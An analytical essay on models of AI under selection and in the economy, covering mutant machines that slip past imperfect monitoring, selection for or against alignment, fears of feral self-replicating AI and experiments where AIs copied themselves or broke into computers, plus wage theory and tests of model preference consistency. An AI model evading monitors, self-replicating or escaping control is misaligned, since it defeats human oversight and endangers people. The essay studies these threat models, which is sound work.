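Modelling AI as a population under selection requires no theory of AI psychology, just as biologists can predict that bacteria that survive an antibiotic will outnumber those that don't without attributing goals to bacteria. The biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, some differences affect how many descendants an individual leaves, and descendants resemble their parents. AI can meet all three, because versions of a model differ, people copy some versions more than others, and a copy runs the same software as the original. Even critics such as the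 philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, agree that AI development can meet these conditions, although they dispute what follows.

### Machines that build machines

Ely and Szentes describe an AI by a single number, h. Firms use machines and electricity to produce new machines and consumption goods. A machine with number h turns its first h units of output into new machines and the rest into consumption goods. It installs its own software on the machines it builds, so they have the same h. Machines last for one period, and the supply of electricity is fixed. People decide how much electricity each machine gets, so they can always unplug it.

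Suppose there are 100 units of electricity, and a machine that uses e units produces 4e/(1 + e) units of output. People consume the most when there are 100 machines. Each machine then uses one unit of electricity and produces two units of output, one to replace itself and one for people, so people consume 100 units in total. The same electricity could instead run 300 machines, but each would produce only enough to replace itself, leaving nothing for people to consume.

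Suppose a copying error creates a few machines with h = 1.1. If buyers can read the software, the market can price these mutants at zero. A firm that runs one pays 1 for electricity, sells 0.9 units of consumption goods and gets nothing for the extra machines, so it does better to unplug the mutant. Ely and Szentes show that prices of this kind keep the efficient economy stable. But if every machine sold for the same price, firms would have no reason to unplug the mutants, and they would spread even though everyone could identify them.

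If buyers can't tell machines apart at all, the mutants get as much electricity as the others and their number grows by 10% each generation. They multiply a millionfold in about 145 generations.

### Why prices miss small mutations

In the most realistic case, buyers have imperfect information. Before buying a machine, they see a reading of how many machines its maker produced, with a random error of at most *a*. An efficient machine's reading can't exceed 1 + *a*, so a higher reading shows that the machine is a mutant. Any lower reading could come from an efficient machine, and since almost all machines are efficient, buyers pay the full price.

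Even if people destroyed all the offspring of every exposed mutant, a mutant would on average leave

h × G(1 + a − h)

surviving copies, where G(1 + a − h) is the probability that its reading stays in the normal range. An efficient machine leaves exactly one copy, so a mutant spreads if its number is above 1. These are the results when the largest possible error is 0.1 and errors become steadily rarer as they approach that limit:

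| Extra machines the mutant builds | Chance of exposure | Surviving copies |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 0.55 |
| 5% | 12.5% | 0.92 |
| 2% | 2% | 0.9996 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 1.005 |
| 0.1% | 0.005% | 1.0009 |

Making a mutation ten times smaller cuts its reproductive advantage to a tenth but its chance of exposure to a hundredth. A slight mutant gives an impossible reading only when the error is close to its maximum, which is very rare. So below some mutation size, the gain from extra copies is always greater than the loss from exposure.

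Better measurement reduces how much extra mutants can build and still spread, but it doesn't stop them from spreading. If the largest error were 0.01, they would have to build less than about 0.02% extra. Ely and Szentes conclude that with any imperfection of this kind, the only stable equilibrium is one in which machines produce only machines. Mutants have no advantage there, because all output already goes into replication.

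This result shows where the economy can settle, but not how long the change takes. In the example with errors of up to 0.1, the fastest-growing mutant takes about 2,800 generations to multiply a millionfold; with errors of up to 0.01, it takes about 276,000. Accurate monitoring could therefore delay the problem for a very long time, depending on how long a generation lasts.

The proof also requires errors near the limit to be rare. If every error up to 0.1 were equally likely, a mutant that built 1% extra would be exposed 5% of the time, and low prices could contain it.

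Ely and Szentes also assume that people can't rewrite the machines' software. In the equilibrium without consumption, electricity is free, so anyone who could install the efficient program on a machine would make a large profit. They rule this out by letting each machine determine the software of the machines it builds.

### Cowen's three changes

The economist Tyler Cowen responded to an early draft by Ely and Szentes with three suggestions, each of which relaxes a different assumption:

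| Suggested change | Assumption it relaxes |
|---|---|
| Let costs rise as production expands | Doubling all inputs doubles output |
| Allow a wider range of contracts between people and machines | People can only destroy a mutant they detect |
| Let mutants multiply at the expense of other machines | Extra machines come at the expense of human consumption |

Rising costs would make it harder for machines to keep multiplying and might leave the economy with fewer of them. But if costs rose equally for all machines, a mutant would still leave more copies than its neighbours, so the higher costs wouldn't remove the cause of the problem.

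Contracts could help more, but they work by offering a reward, and a machine whose h is fixed can't respond to one. Cowen's second change would turn the members of the population into agents with preferences, and the modeller would again need to know what those preferences are.

The third change could protect people if machines used many different inputs, because mutants might then compete mainly with one another for parts that have no other use. It would protect people less if the scarce input were electricity, which households also need.

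### Helpfulness as insurance

In Ely and Szentes' model, a machine gains nothing by being useful to people unless buyers can see that it is. The novelist Samuel Butler suggested in 1863 that machines would depend on people and so would treat them kindly. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, ask under what conditions natural selection would make this true.

The model divides AI into lineages, each made up of copies that share the same policy, such as one family of models. In every cycle of training and deployment, a self-directed copy uses all its resources to finance more copies, while an aligned copy spends a fraction c of its resources on a service to people. A healthier human population could help AI to grow, but rival lineages would share that benefit without providing the service, so it gives the aligned lineage no advantage.

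Shared failures can affect which AI copies survive. Copies in a lineage may depend on the same software, data centres and power supply, so one fault can disable all of them. Lo and Zhao assume this happens with probability p in each cycle. In their model, people then restore each aligned copy with probability s and each self-directed copy with probability 1 − s. The lineage may also be able to restore some copies itself.

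Rare failures matter a great deal because growth compounds. A population that grows by 50% in each of nine cycles and then loses 99% of its members ends smaller than it began. A lineage that helps people some of the time grows a little more slowly in normal cycles but recovers better after a failure.

If people offer only restoration, the share of aligned behaviour that gives a lineage the fastest long-run growth is

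p/c − (1 − p) × (1 − s + k) ÷ (2s − 1),

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. Here k is the lineage's capacity to restore itself divided by people's capacity to restore it. The formula applies when s is above one half. If people restore both kinds of copy equally often, selection favours no alignment at all.

With a 2% chance of failure per cycle and a cost of helping of 10%, the formula gives these shares:

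| How accurately people restore helpful copies (s) | k = 0 | k = 0.1 | k = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 10% | 0.4% |
| 95% | 15% | 4% | 0% |
| 90% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| 85% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Alignment disappears if people's accuracy falls below about 86%, even when the lineage can't restore itself. It also disappears once the lineage's capacity to restore itself exceeds about a fifth of people's capacity to restore it, however accurate people are. An AI population can therefore stop benefiting from helpfulness long before it becomes independent of people.

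Lo and Zhao describe three ways this could happen. A lineage might put resources into its own backups. Once backups protect it more than helping people does for the same resources, selection replaces all of the help with backups. AI systems might also become so numerous that people's limited capacity to restore them no longer makes a difference. Finally, people might stop checking which systems are helpful, because checking takes effort and those who don't check still get most of the benefits.

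### Some alignment, but too little

Selection sets the aligned share at the level that is best for the lineage's growth. That level depends on how often failures happen, how much helping slows that growth and how people respond, but not on how much self-directed behaviour harms people. The aligned share may therefore be too low for people to survive.

Lo and Zhao assume that aligned activity increases human population growth, that self-directed activity reduces it, and that both effects become stronger as AI becomes more numerous relative to people. If AI can outgrow people without their help and its influence has no upper limit, people survive only if the aligned share exceeds

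harm per self-directed act ÷ (benefit per aligned act + harm per self-directed act).

If a self-directed act does as much harm as an aligned act does good, at least half of AI activity must be aligned for people to survive. In the example, selection favours an aligned share of at most 20%. People would survive at that level only if the harm were less than a quarter of the good.

The outcome can also depend on luck. In one set of simulations, a larger human population could restore more AI, which made helping people more worthwhile for AI, but AI could also restore itself. People came out ahead in 52% of 1,000 random sequences of failures. In two runs that began in the same state, people flourished after five early failures but declined towards extinction after only one. The extra failures gave the human population time to grow before AI became too numerous. If AI can't restore itself at all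 and people's capacity to restore it shrinks as their numbers fall, AI can't drive them to extinction, because its own population collapses first.

Lo and Zhao also find that direct human control over replication can favour alignment, but doesn't guarantee that it is genuine or lasting.

The shares in the example are low largely because it leaves out payment. If people also reward aligned copies in normal times, and the reward covers the cost of helping, selection favours full alignment. With perfect targeting and a cost of 10%, a reward worth 10% of a copy's normal earnings would be enough. Customers who pay for useful AI services already provide something like this reward, so the pessimistic thresholds fit today's economy less well than one in which AI no longer earns its resources from human customers.

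The assumption that copies act independently also matters. If all copies in a lineage did the same thing in each cycle, a mixture would no longer work as insurance, and selection would favour either full alignment or none. With perfect targeting and the same probabilities and costs as before, full alignment would win only if the lineage's own capacity were below about 0.6% of people's. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that the main parameters are hard to estimate and present the thresholds as theoretical conditions instead of forecasts.

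### Breeding AI

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that competition between companies and between countries would favour selfish, power-seeking AI. Boudry and Friederich reply that he relies on what blind selection does in nature, whereas people choose which AI systems to develop, release and withdraw. They compare this to domestication, which biologists usually define as human control over an animal's reproduction. Breeders have made many kinds of dog gentle and obedient by preventing aggressive dogs from breeding. This meets Lewontin's three conditions as fully as evolution in the wild does but produces very different animals. Caplan's owners of emulations, who copy the most docile people, would be breeders in the same sense.

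Competition doesn't necessarily make selection blind. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and governments regulate it. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI is harder to regulate, since it has many more uses and is harder to understand. But they point out that farmers bred plants and animals for thousands of years without knowing about genes. Their selection wasn't blind, even though some of their potatoes were poisonous.

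This answer fails in Ely and Szentes' model when buyers reject a machine only if its maker's reading proves that something is wrong. These buyers also judge machines by results without understanding the software, and they lose control because they wait for proof. A breeder can act on weaker evidence. In the example with errors of up to 0.1, scrapping the 1% of new machines whose makers had the highest readings would stop even the smallest mutants from spreading and would reduce consumption by about 1%. No firm would do this on its own, because almost every machine it scrapped would be sound and another firm would buy it, so someone would have to impose the rule on the whole market.

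Domestication doesn't make AI safe. Boudry and Friederich note that people have bred some dogs to be vicious, and that an army could select AI for its ability to kill. They argue only that selfishness is unlikely to emerge by accident while people control reproduction. They agree that AI systems could become very dangerous if they "go feral", copying themselves and competing without human supervision.

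### Whether breeders could keep control

The evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels think the comparison with domestication is too reassuring. In April 2026 they published a warning about "evolvable AI" in PNAS. According to The Living Library's summary, *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment.

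They argue that even if developers select AI the way breeders select animals and crops, they could lose control of it. Farmers selected cows for milk and maize for large cobs, and neither trait helped the cows or the maize escape. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, which could help it escape. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that chess programs have far surpassed the best human players without becoming harder to control. This is weak evidence about AI agents, because a chess program can only choose moves, whereas an agent may be able to write software and operate other computers. But Boudry is right that ability alone doesn't create a tendency to escape. Selection produces that tendency only if systems that evade control leave more copies than systems that don't.

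The PNAS paper also points out that when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can copy and modify it. Some users may then select for addictive content or skill at hacking, even if the developer selected for docility. Boudry replies that thousands of independent farmers and dog owners bred in different directions too, and that AI bred by criminals still reflects what those criminals want. This is a good reply to the claim that such selection is blind, but it is less reassuring about safety, because independent breeders can't enforce a common rule. If one scraps a suspicious system, another can keep copying it.

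Imperfect control can make matters worse. The three researchers compare it to antibiotics, which kill most bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply (HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*). They therefore want AI reproduction to stay under complete, centralised human control. Boudry agrees that feral AI would be hard to eradicate, but he expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AI helping the defenders. He argues that predators rarely wipe out their prey, though he acknowledges that early humans wiped out several species of large animals. That exception is important because early humans were much more intelligent than their prey.

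Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, add that breeders of complex AI can test only its behaviour, so they may miss failures that are rare but catastrophic. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers to do so. They accept that evolution did not produce this behaviour. The experiments do show that AI systems can copy themselves, which is one step a feral population would need. The copies would also have to obtain computing power, avoid removal and pass on differences that affect how many further copies they make.

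### Who decides what gets copied

Both sides agree that AI evolving without human control would be dangerous, but they disagree about how close that is. This depends mainly on who or what decides which systems multiply. As long as a company chooses which AI system to run on each new server, a system's tendency to seek more copies of itself won't increase its numbers unless the company also wants more copies. In Ely and Szentes' model, no company makes that choice, because machines install their own software on whatever they build. The model therefore describes today's AI industry poorly, but it better describes an economy in which AI builds and sets up its own successors.

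Boudry and Friederich suggest that advanced AI might plan its own development, choosing which features to keep. People could therefore lose control of AI development without blind selection taking over. The outcome would then depend on the AI's goals, so a modeller would again have to treat the AI as a deliberate agent.

Human control can also weaken gradually, for example if people approve each new system but rely on older systems to design and test it. Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that the distinction between breeders and ecosystems will be hard to use in regulation until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. Regulators could start by measuring how many copies run without a person's approval, whether changes in one copy pass to the next, and whether the variants that spread are the ones people chose.

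## The case that categories drawn from people do not fit AI

Some critics think takeoff models use the wrong categories. An economist who asks what an AI wants, how many AIs are competing or whether an AI is a worker is using concepts that people developed to describe one another. Most disputes about the models concern numbers, such as how easily machines can replace workers or how quickly ideas get harder to find, but these critics think better numbers wouldn't help.

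### Intelligence without a lasting agent

The engineer Eric Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, aimed this criticism at the rational agent, the decision-maker with a utility function that economists and AI safety researchers both use. Researchers often treat the rational agent as a neutral description of any intelligent system. Drexler points out that theorists invented it as an idealised person. It leaves out human values and human mistakes, but it keeps the role that a mind plays for an animal, which is to guide one individual through life. Drexler calls this role a "mind-shaped slot", and argues that AI need not fill it:

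| | Animals and people | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Where new individuals come from | Birth and growth | Downloading a file |
| What they learn from | Their own experience | Data pooled from many sources |
| How knowledge spreads | Teaching and imitation | Copying the trained model |
| What counts as success | Leaving descendants | Doing a task well |
| Existing continuously | Necessary | Optional |
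| Pursuing goals in the wider world | Necessary | Optional |

Drexler suggests thinking of advanced AI as a collection of services. Each performs a limited task, such as translating a text, designing a chip or predicting whether people would approve of a plan. Developing new services is also a task that other services can do. One might propose a design for a new AI system, a second might train it, and a third might look for faults. AI research could then speed itself up without any system that rewrites itself or wants to improve.

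Drexler's criticism therefore does not affect the growth equations. The feedback loops that Davidson and colleagues describe need research labour, which a collection of services can supply as well as a single agent can. The criticism instead challenges models like Growiec and Prettner's, in which one AI with one objective decides for everyone.

Drexler argues that an AI system can make consistent choices without caring about anything beyond its task. A defender of the agent model could use a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern to argue otherwise. They showed that anyone whose choices are consistent, in a precise sense, acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility function, so an advanced AI that chooses consistently seems to be a utility maximiser. Drexler replies that the theorem's conditions are very easy to meet. A program that does nothing meets them, and so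 does one that only translates whatever text it receives, however intelligent it is.

A group of agents can also be inconsistent even when each agent is consistent. Suppose three services rank plans A, B and C from best to worst. The first ranks them ABC, the second BCA and the third CAB. By majority vote, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so no utility function can represent the group's preferences. Drexler adds that someone who uses several services can ask one to criticise another's advice, which is not possible with a single agent.

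These arguments show that capable AI doesn't have to be a single agent with broad goals, but they don't rule out someone building one. Drexler accepts that people could assemble services into such an agent, and that one might also emerge by accident. He also expected general-purpose agents to offer little that services couldn't, yet AI companies now compete to sell agents that work on long projects. Those agents have features of both a person and a service. An agent that spends a day on a software project pursues a goal through many steps, as a person would. But its developer starts it on demand, runs it from the same file as many others and can end it when the project is finished. Drexler's table has held up better as a description of how companies make and run AI than of what their customers want it to do.

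### Counting AIs and finding the edge of a firm

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit (2026), in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, extends the criticism to the basic vocabulary of economics. Kulveit describes an economic model as a projection of a very complicated world onto about ten numbers and a few equations. Choosing what to keep is harder than solving the equations, and economists may not notice when a choice that suits an economy of people stops working, because they rarely write such choices down.

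The division between capital and labour is a modelling choice. Unlike a tractor, a farmer makes decisions, learns new tasks, cannot be owned, and takes about twenty years to grow up. Economists could use the single word "labour" for all these traits because they nearly always occurred together. AI separates them, because companies can own it and quickly build more of it, as with tractors, but it can also decide, learn and invent. Slavery was an earlier exception, and Kulveit notes that it is unclear whether slaves in a slave economy count as labour or as capital.

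Economists also assume that they can count the players in a market. This is easy with people but harder with AI, because a company can copy an AI, train the copies differently so that they diverge, or merge several versions into one. The count affects prices. In a textbook model where sellers of the same product each choose how much to offer, the price gets closer to running costs as the number of sellers grows. If a 1% rise in price cuts demand by 2%, a single seller charges twice its running costs, while a thousand independent sellers charge only about 0.05% more than theirs. A thousand copies of one AI are like the single seller if they act together, and like the thousand independent sellers if each pursues its own profit.

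For now, a modeller can count companies instead of copies, because companies decide what their AI systems charge. That solution fails if AIs start to trade on their own account. For example, if an AI that owes $100 splits into two, a court would have to decide which copy owes the money.

Counting companies may also get harder. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that a company does a job itself when managing the work costs less than arranging it through the market. Suppose a job costs $40 to supervise in-house and $50 to arrange with an outside supplier, so the company keeps it in-house. If AI cuts the cost of supervision to $2 and the cost of arranging a supplier to $1, the company will buy the service from outside. If those two figures are swapped, it will keep the job in-house. Much cheaper coordination could therefore shrink firms into networks of tiny suppliers or let them grow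 until a few run most of the economy. AI could also make outside deals more expensive by making fraud easier.

Kulveit concludes that nobody can predict whether firms will grow or shrink. This is a serious problem for results that depend on competition. For example, Hanson's argument that wages fall to the cost of hardware holds only if there are many rival sellers.

### Comparative advantage when companies can copy workers

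Economists often answer fears about automation with the principle of comparative advantage. But that argument relies on workers having limited time. A lawyer pays an accountant to prepare her tax return only because any hour she spends on it is an hour she can't bill to clients.

Suppose that an AI can both advise clients and write reports, and that each page of a report costs one cent in computing. The AI doesn't have to stop advising clients to write, because its owner can start another copy. A page therefore costs only what it takes to run that copy, not the fees the AI would have lost. Nobody will pay a person more than one cent for the same page, so someone who writes one page an hour can earn at most about one cent an hour from that work. Kulveit points out that comparative advantage is compatible with wages 10,000 times below the minimum wage, which in the United States would be less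 than a tenth of a cent an hour.

Both sides can still gain from trade. If a buyer pays the person 0.8 cents for a page, the buyer saves 0.2 cents and the person is 0.8 cents better off. But people may not be able to live on such a wage, as Korinek pointed out in his interview with AEI. He added that they might stop finding it worthwhile to work at all. Comparative advantage determines which tasks each side should do, as *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* explains, but not what anyone gets paid. The person may not even get the 0.8 cents, because explaining the job and waiting an hour for the page could easily cost the buyer more than the 0.2 cents saved.

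Cheap AI would also reduce the prices of many goods, which could make up for lower wages. In his lecture *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek says the effect on workers depends on how fast the prices of the things they buy fall compared with their wages. He expects wages to fall faster than the price of energy, and producing food takes a lot of energy.

The main reply is that computing power is limited too. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* gives the example of a radiologist who talks to patients and weighs up their treatment. An AI could use the computing power needed for those conversations to examine thousands of other scans instead, so using it to talk to patients may be wasteful. If computing power is scarce, the cost of an extra copy includes what its computing power could have earned elsewhere. If a shortage raised the price of computing a thousandfold, the cost of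 the page would rise from one cent to $10, and the person could then earn up to $10 an hour. The economics writer Noah Smith has used comparative advantage to argue that people might keep well-paid jobs however good AI gets, though he stresses in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that he claimed only that this is possible.

This reply is correct about the theory, but it makes wages depend on a shortage of computing. When computing is expensive, companies can profit by building more chips, so the shortage protects wages only while something, such as a lack of factories or a legal limit, restricts production.

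Restrepo offers a different reason for optimism. In his model, if a small group of workers left the AI economy and produced things in the old way, each would produce as much as before AI. If they had been earning less than that, their departure would raise total output. But a competitive economy already arranges work so that no such move can raise output, so average wages can't be below their old level. In the example, the person would give up writing pages for a cent and find other work.

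This argument assumes that workers need nothing scarce except their own skills and computing power. A real community without AI would also need land, energy and materials, and would have to outbid AI companies for them. Restrepo acknowledges that the result for wages then no longer holds, but shows that the sum of wages and income from land and other scarce resources would still rise. People who own land would therefore be safe as long as they keep it, but those who have only their labour to sell might not be.

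Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* guesses that wages have a one-in-three chance of falling that low within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within 100. It adds that people could still live well on dividends, government support or charity. The people in this debate mostly agree about the theory of trade, but disagree about how cheap and capable AI will become and how many jobs customers will want a human to do.

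### Which published conclusions would fail

A commenter on Kulveit's essay agreed that economists can easily build rigorous models that are badly misguided, but asked for a published model whose conclusion fails once AIs can be consumers or can change what people want. The commenter doubted that either change would overturn forecasts of explosive growth or a falling labour share.

Kulveit's essay gives two examples of the work it criticises, Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* and Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century*. The first is a weak example of a mistake about categories. Korinek, Jones and colleagues get both small and very large gains from the same theorem by changing the inputs, so if Acemoglu's estimate is too low, his inputs could be the reason. The second is a better example because it is about how wealth will be divided among people, which would change if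 AIs owned some of the wealth or if governments stopped protecting property.

The commenter is largely right about growth. In the example economy that could build its own labour, growth depends on how much the owners of machines save, not on whether those owners are people or machines that own themselves. Growth would stop if the owners spent all their income on their own pleasures, whether they were humans or AIs.

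The forecast that labour's share of income will fall depends on whose labour is counted. If statisticians counted AIs' earnings as wages, as Hanson does for ems, labour's share could rise even as people's share fell towards zero. The forecast still holds if it refers to human labour, which is what most of these economists mean. The conclusions most at risk are about who owns what, how well off people are and how competitive markets will be.

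### Hardware and software instead of capital and labour

Economists can also redraw the categories without abandoning standard growth theory. Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024), in *Hardware and software*, start from physics. Producing anything takes physical action, which uses energy, and instructions, which are information. They call whatever performs the action hardware and whatever supplies the instructions software:

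output = F(human muscle + machines, human thinking + digital software).

The line between hardware and software divides both labour and capital. A bricklayer's arms and a robot's motors are hardware, while the bricklayer's knowledge and the robot's program are software. Muscles and machines can replace each other, and human thinking and AI can in principle do the same. But hardware can't replace software, because production requires both physical action and instructions.

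The full formula is

Y = F(ζN + K, A(hN + ψχK)),

where N is the number of people, ζ is the muscle power each one supplies and h is their skill. K is the stock of machines, χ is the share of it that consists of computers, and ψ is the quality of the algorithms they run. A is technological knowledge, which multiplies only the software term, because better technology means better instructions. If machines do all the physical work (ζ = 0) and there are no computers (χ = 0), the formula becomes Y = F(K, AhN), the ordinary model of capital and labour. Capital and labour are therefore a special case that suited the industrial age.

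The important feature is that K appears twice. Copying digital software costs almost nothing, so it can run on every available computer, and building more computers adds to both hardware and software. Suppose 100 people each supply one unit of instructions, their muscle power is negligible, and output equals whichever is scarcer, hardware or software:

| Units of machinery | Output if only people supply instructions | Output if each unit of machinery also supplies two units of software |
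|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10,000 |

In the middle column, people become the bottleneck at 100 units, and adding more machines after that does not raise output. In the last column, there is always enough software, so output grows as fast as the stock of machines.

Growiec and colleagues use the framework to explain why the Industrial Revolution is a poor guide to what happens when machines replace thinking as well as muscle. In that period, machines replaced muscle, which made human thinking scarcer and better paid. In the formula, this pattern reverses once software is abundant. An extra hour of human thinking then adds almost nothing, while an hour of muscle power is still worth as much as the same lifting done by a machine. That is very little, because the framework counts skill as software, and a day of muscle power without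 skill provides about as much energy as ten cents' worth of electricity.

The framework also predicts that, as AI improves, income should shift from the owners of software to the owners of computers, because computers become the scarce input. A model with a single category of capital can't make this prediction. The prediction assumes that software spreads freely, because a company that kept the best AI model secret could go on charging for it.

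Growiec and colleagues expect economic growth to accelerate about tenfold. If AI can do all essential thinking, output eventually grows as fast as computing power, which they estimate grows 20–30% a year based on past trends. That rate is doubtful as a long-run forecast because much of the past growth came from more efficient chips, and they themselves argue that physics limits such gains. Once those gains run out, computing power can grow only as fast as people save and build.

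Even with new categories, the forecast depends on having the right value for the elasticity of substitution between human thinking and digital software. If some essential thinking always needs a person, the framework predicts ordinary growth of 2–3% a year, or a slowdown. Growiec and colleagues set the elasticity at 0.36 for the United States between 1968 and 2019, which makes the two complements, but their main forecast requires it to rise above 1. They chose 0.36 and other values so that the model would roughly reproduce past growth and labour's share of income, so its good fit is not an independent test.

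The measurements are also uncertain, because nobody records how much of a job is physical and how much is mental. In the main estimate, digital software accounts for 28% of American growth over the period and physical machinery for 24%. In another estimate, which uses data from West Germany to let the content of each job change over time, the figures are 47% and 12%.

The framework forecasts faster growth and a vanishing human labour share, as do most models that treat AI as capital. This supports the commenter's view that neither result depends on where economists draw the line between capital and labour. But the framework resolves only one of Kulveit's objections. It still treats AI as something that people own and use, with no goals or consumption of its own. In *The Hardware-Software Framework*, a summary for non-economists, Growiec writes that he now studies existential risk because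 he has come to think that future growth will most likely no longer benefit humanity. Whether he is right depends on what AI systems do with their share of control over the economy, which is not a variable in his formula.

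## Whether present AI systems behave like the agents in the models

When economists let an AI choose for itself in a model, they usually give it a utility function, as Growiec and Prettner do for the AI that takes over. To check whether real AI systems choose as if they had one, researchers offer a language model thousands of choices and look for contradictions.

There is good evidence that AI systems choose fairly consistently in narrow tests. The evidence on whether they choose as people do is patchy, and there is very little on whether systems able to drive a takeoff would behave the same way. These questions are separate, since a chess program can choose consistently without choosing as a person would, and people often contradict themselves.

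### What a utility function requires

An agent's choices fit a utility function only if they meet three conditions:

- The agent can compare any two outcomes, even if it finds them equally good.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C.
- It responds to the outcomes themselves, whatever the wording of the options and whichever comes first.

For gambles, economists usually add that a gamble is worth the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

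Inconsistent preferences can cost money. Suppose an AI managing someone's savings prefers fund A to fund B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $1 to swap into a fund it prefers. If it starts with A, it will pay to swap to C, then to B, then back to A, losing $3. A trader can repeat this cycle.

Language models don't always give the same answer twice, so researchers allow for noise. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, use the formula

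probability of choosing A over B = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) ÷ √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ is the size of the noise around it, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. If the averages differ by 1 and the expression under the root equals 1, the model chooses the better outcome 84% of the time. A good fit means that a single ranking explains most of the choices. It doesn't mean that the AI has large ambitions, since even a program that only translates text can be perfectly consistent, as Drexler pointed out.

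### Rankings that hold together

Early tests gave mixed results. According to *Revealed Rationality* (2026), in 2023 Chen and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to divide budgets between two goods. Its choices averaged above 0.997 on an index where 1 means no contradictions, higher than people scored in similar experiments. But GPT-4 Turbo, a stronger model, did only 33% better than guessing on tests of economic reasoning in strategic settings. In later tests, almost every model barely beat guessing on problems about maximising profit.

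Hadfield and Koh cite these poor scores, from Raman and colleagues, as a reason for doubt. The scores are too old to describe current AI systems, but they show that an AI can be consistent without being good at working out which choice serves its goal. Economic models usually assume that agents are both.

Mazeika and colleagues asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. If a model chose at random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle like the one with the three funds, but in the largest models fewer than 1% did. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the probability-weighted average utility of its possible outcomes. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option they had ranked highest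 in the paired choices more than 60% of the time.

Newer models also give coherent rankings. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted rankings for seven models, and these rankings correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had 12 models choose between investments. Eleven scored at least 0.957 out of 1 for transitivity, and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857.

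In those tests a model's choice has no consequence for the model. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) instead had each of 20 models start work on the option it chose, and found that more capable models had fewer cycles. Part of this trend comes from weaker models that favour an option because of its position on the page. When the researchers left out the models with the strongest position bias, the trend weakened for choices between questions to answer and nearly vanished for choices between professional tasks.

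### Rankings that change with the question

Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave the same model similar choices between 11 countries but let it answer "no preference", which it did every time. When they removed that option, the model's answers again produced a ranking of countries.

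An AI with one utility function could consistently value all lives equally or rank them, but it shouldn't switch between the two when the answer options change. I would put little trust in the size of the ten-to-one ratio in the original finding. A defender of the finding could say that the model has weak preferences and reveals them only when forced to choose, as a person might, but a ratio that large doesn't fit a weak preference.

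Khan and colleagues also found that trivial changes to a survey, such as reversing the order of the answer options, often shifted a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

 

Buchanan and Foster found similar weaknesses in choices between investments. Adding a third investment that is worse in every way shouldn't affect how a model compares the first two. On a scale where 1 means no effect, the 12 models scored between 0.12 and 0.92. The models usually still ranked the two investments in the same order, but the strength of their preference changed, which alters the choice only when the two are close. Close choices matter in markets because prices depend on buyers and sellers who are nearly indifferent. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) finds the same problem in judgments in dollars, which no single stable utility function can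 reproduce.

Contradictions could still be random slips around one ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested this on seven models that anyone can download. Suppose a model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. If it has one ranking and every item has the same kind of noise, it must pick A over C at least 80% of the time. All seven models broke this rule, even when the researchers kept the wording and order fixed.

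A model can break the rule and still fit Mazeika and colleagues' formula, which lets the noise differ between outcomes. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and A is much noisier than the others. The model might then choose B over C 84% of the time but A over C only 69% of the time. But the formula can't produce a cycle of preferences, and Chawla and colleagues give an example of one. When asked whom a runaway car should hit, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

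They suggest that a model holds several rankings and draws on one at a time, so its choices combine like the votes of Drexler's three services. In moral dilemmas, DeepSeek-R1 14B behaved as if it had about five rankings, and Gemma 4 31B as if it had one. A single ranking fitted best in eight of the 28 combinations of model and task. Several rankings also fitted some models' answers better than one when they compared the half-lives of atoms. Those questions have right answers, so part of the variety in rankings probably comes from uncertain knowledge.

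It is unclear what the agent is in these tests. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the classical theory describes one agent choosing within a budget, whereas tests of language models treat the prompt as the budget and the generated text as the purchase. Prompts can also assign a role, and *Revealed Rationality* reports that models choose much less consistently when told to act as an economist or a biotechnology expert. Economists then have to decide whether the agent is the model or the role.

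### Whether preferences change behaviour

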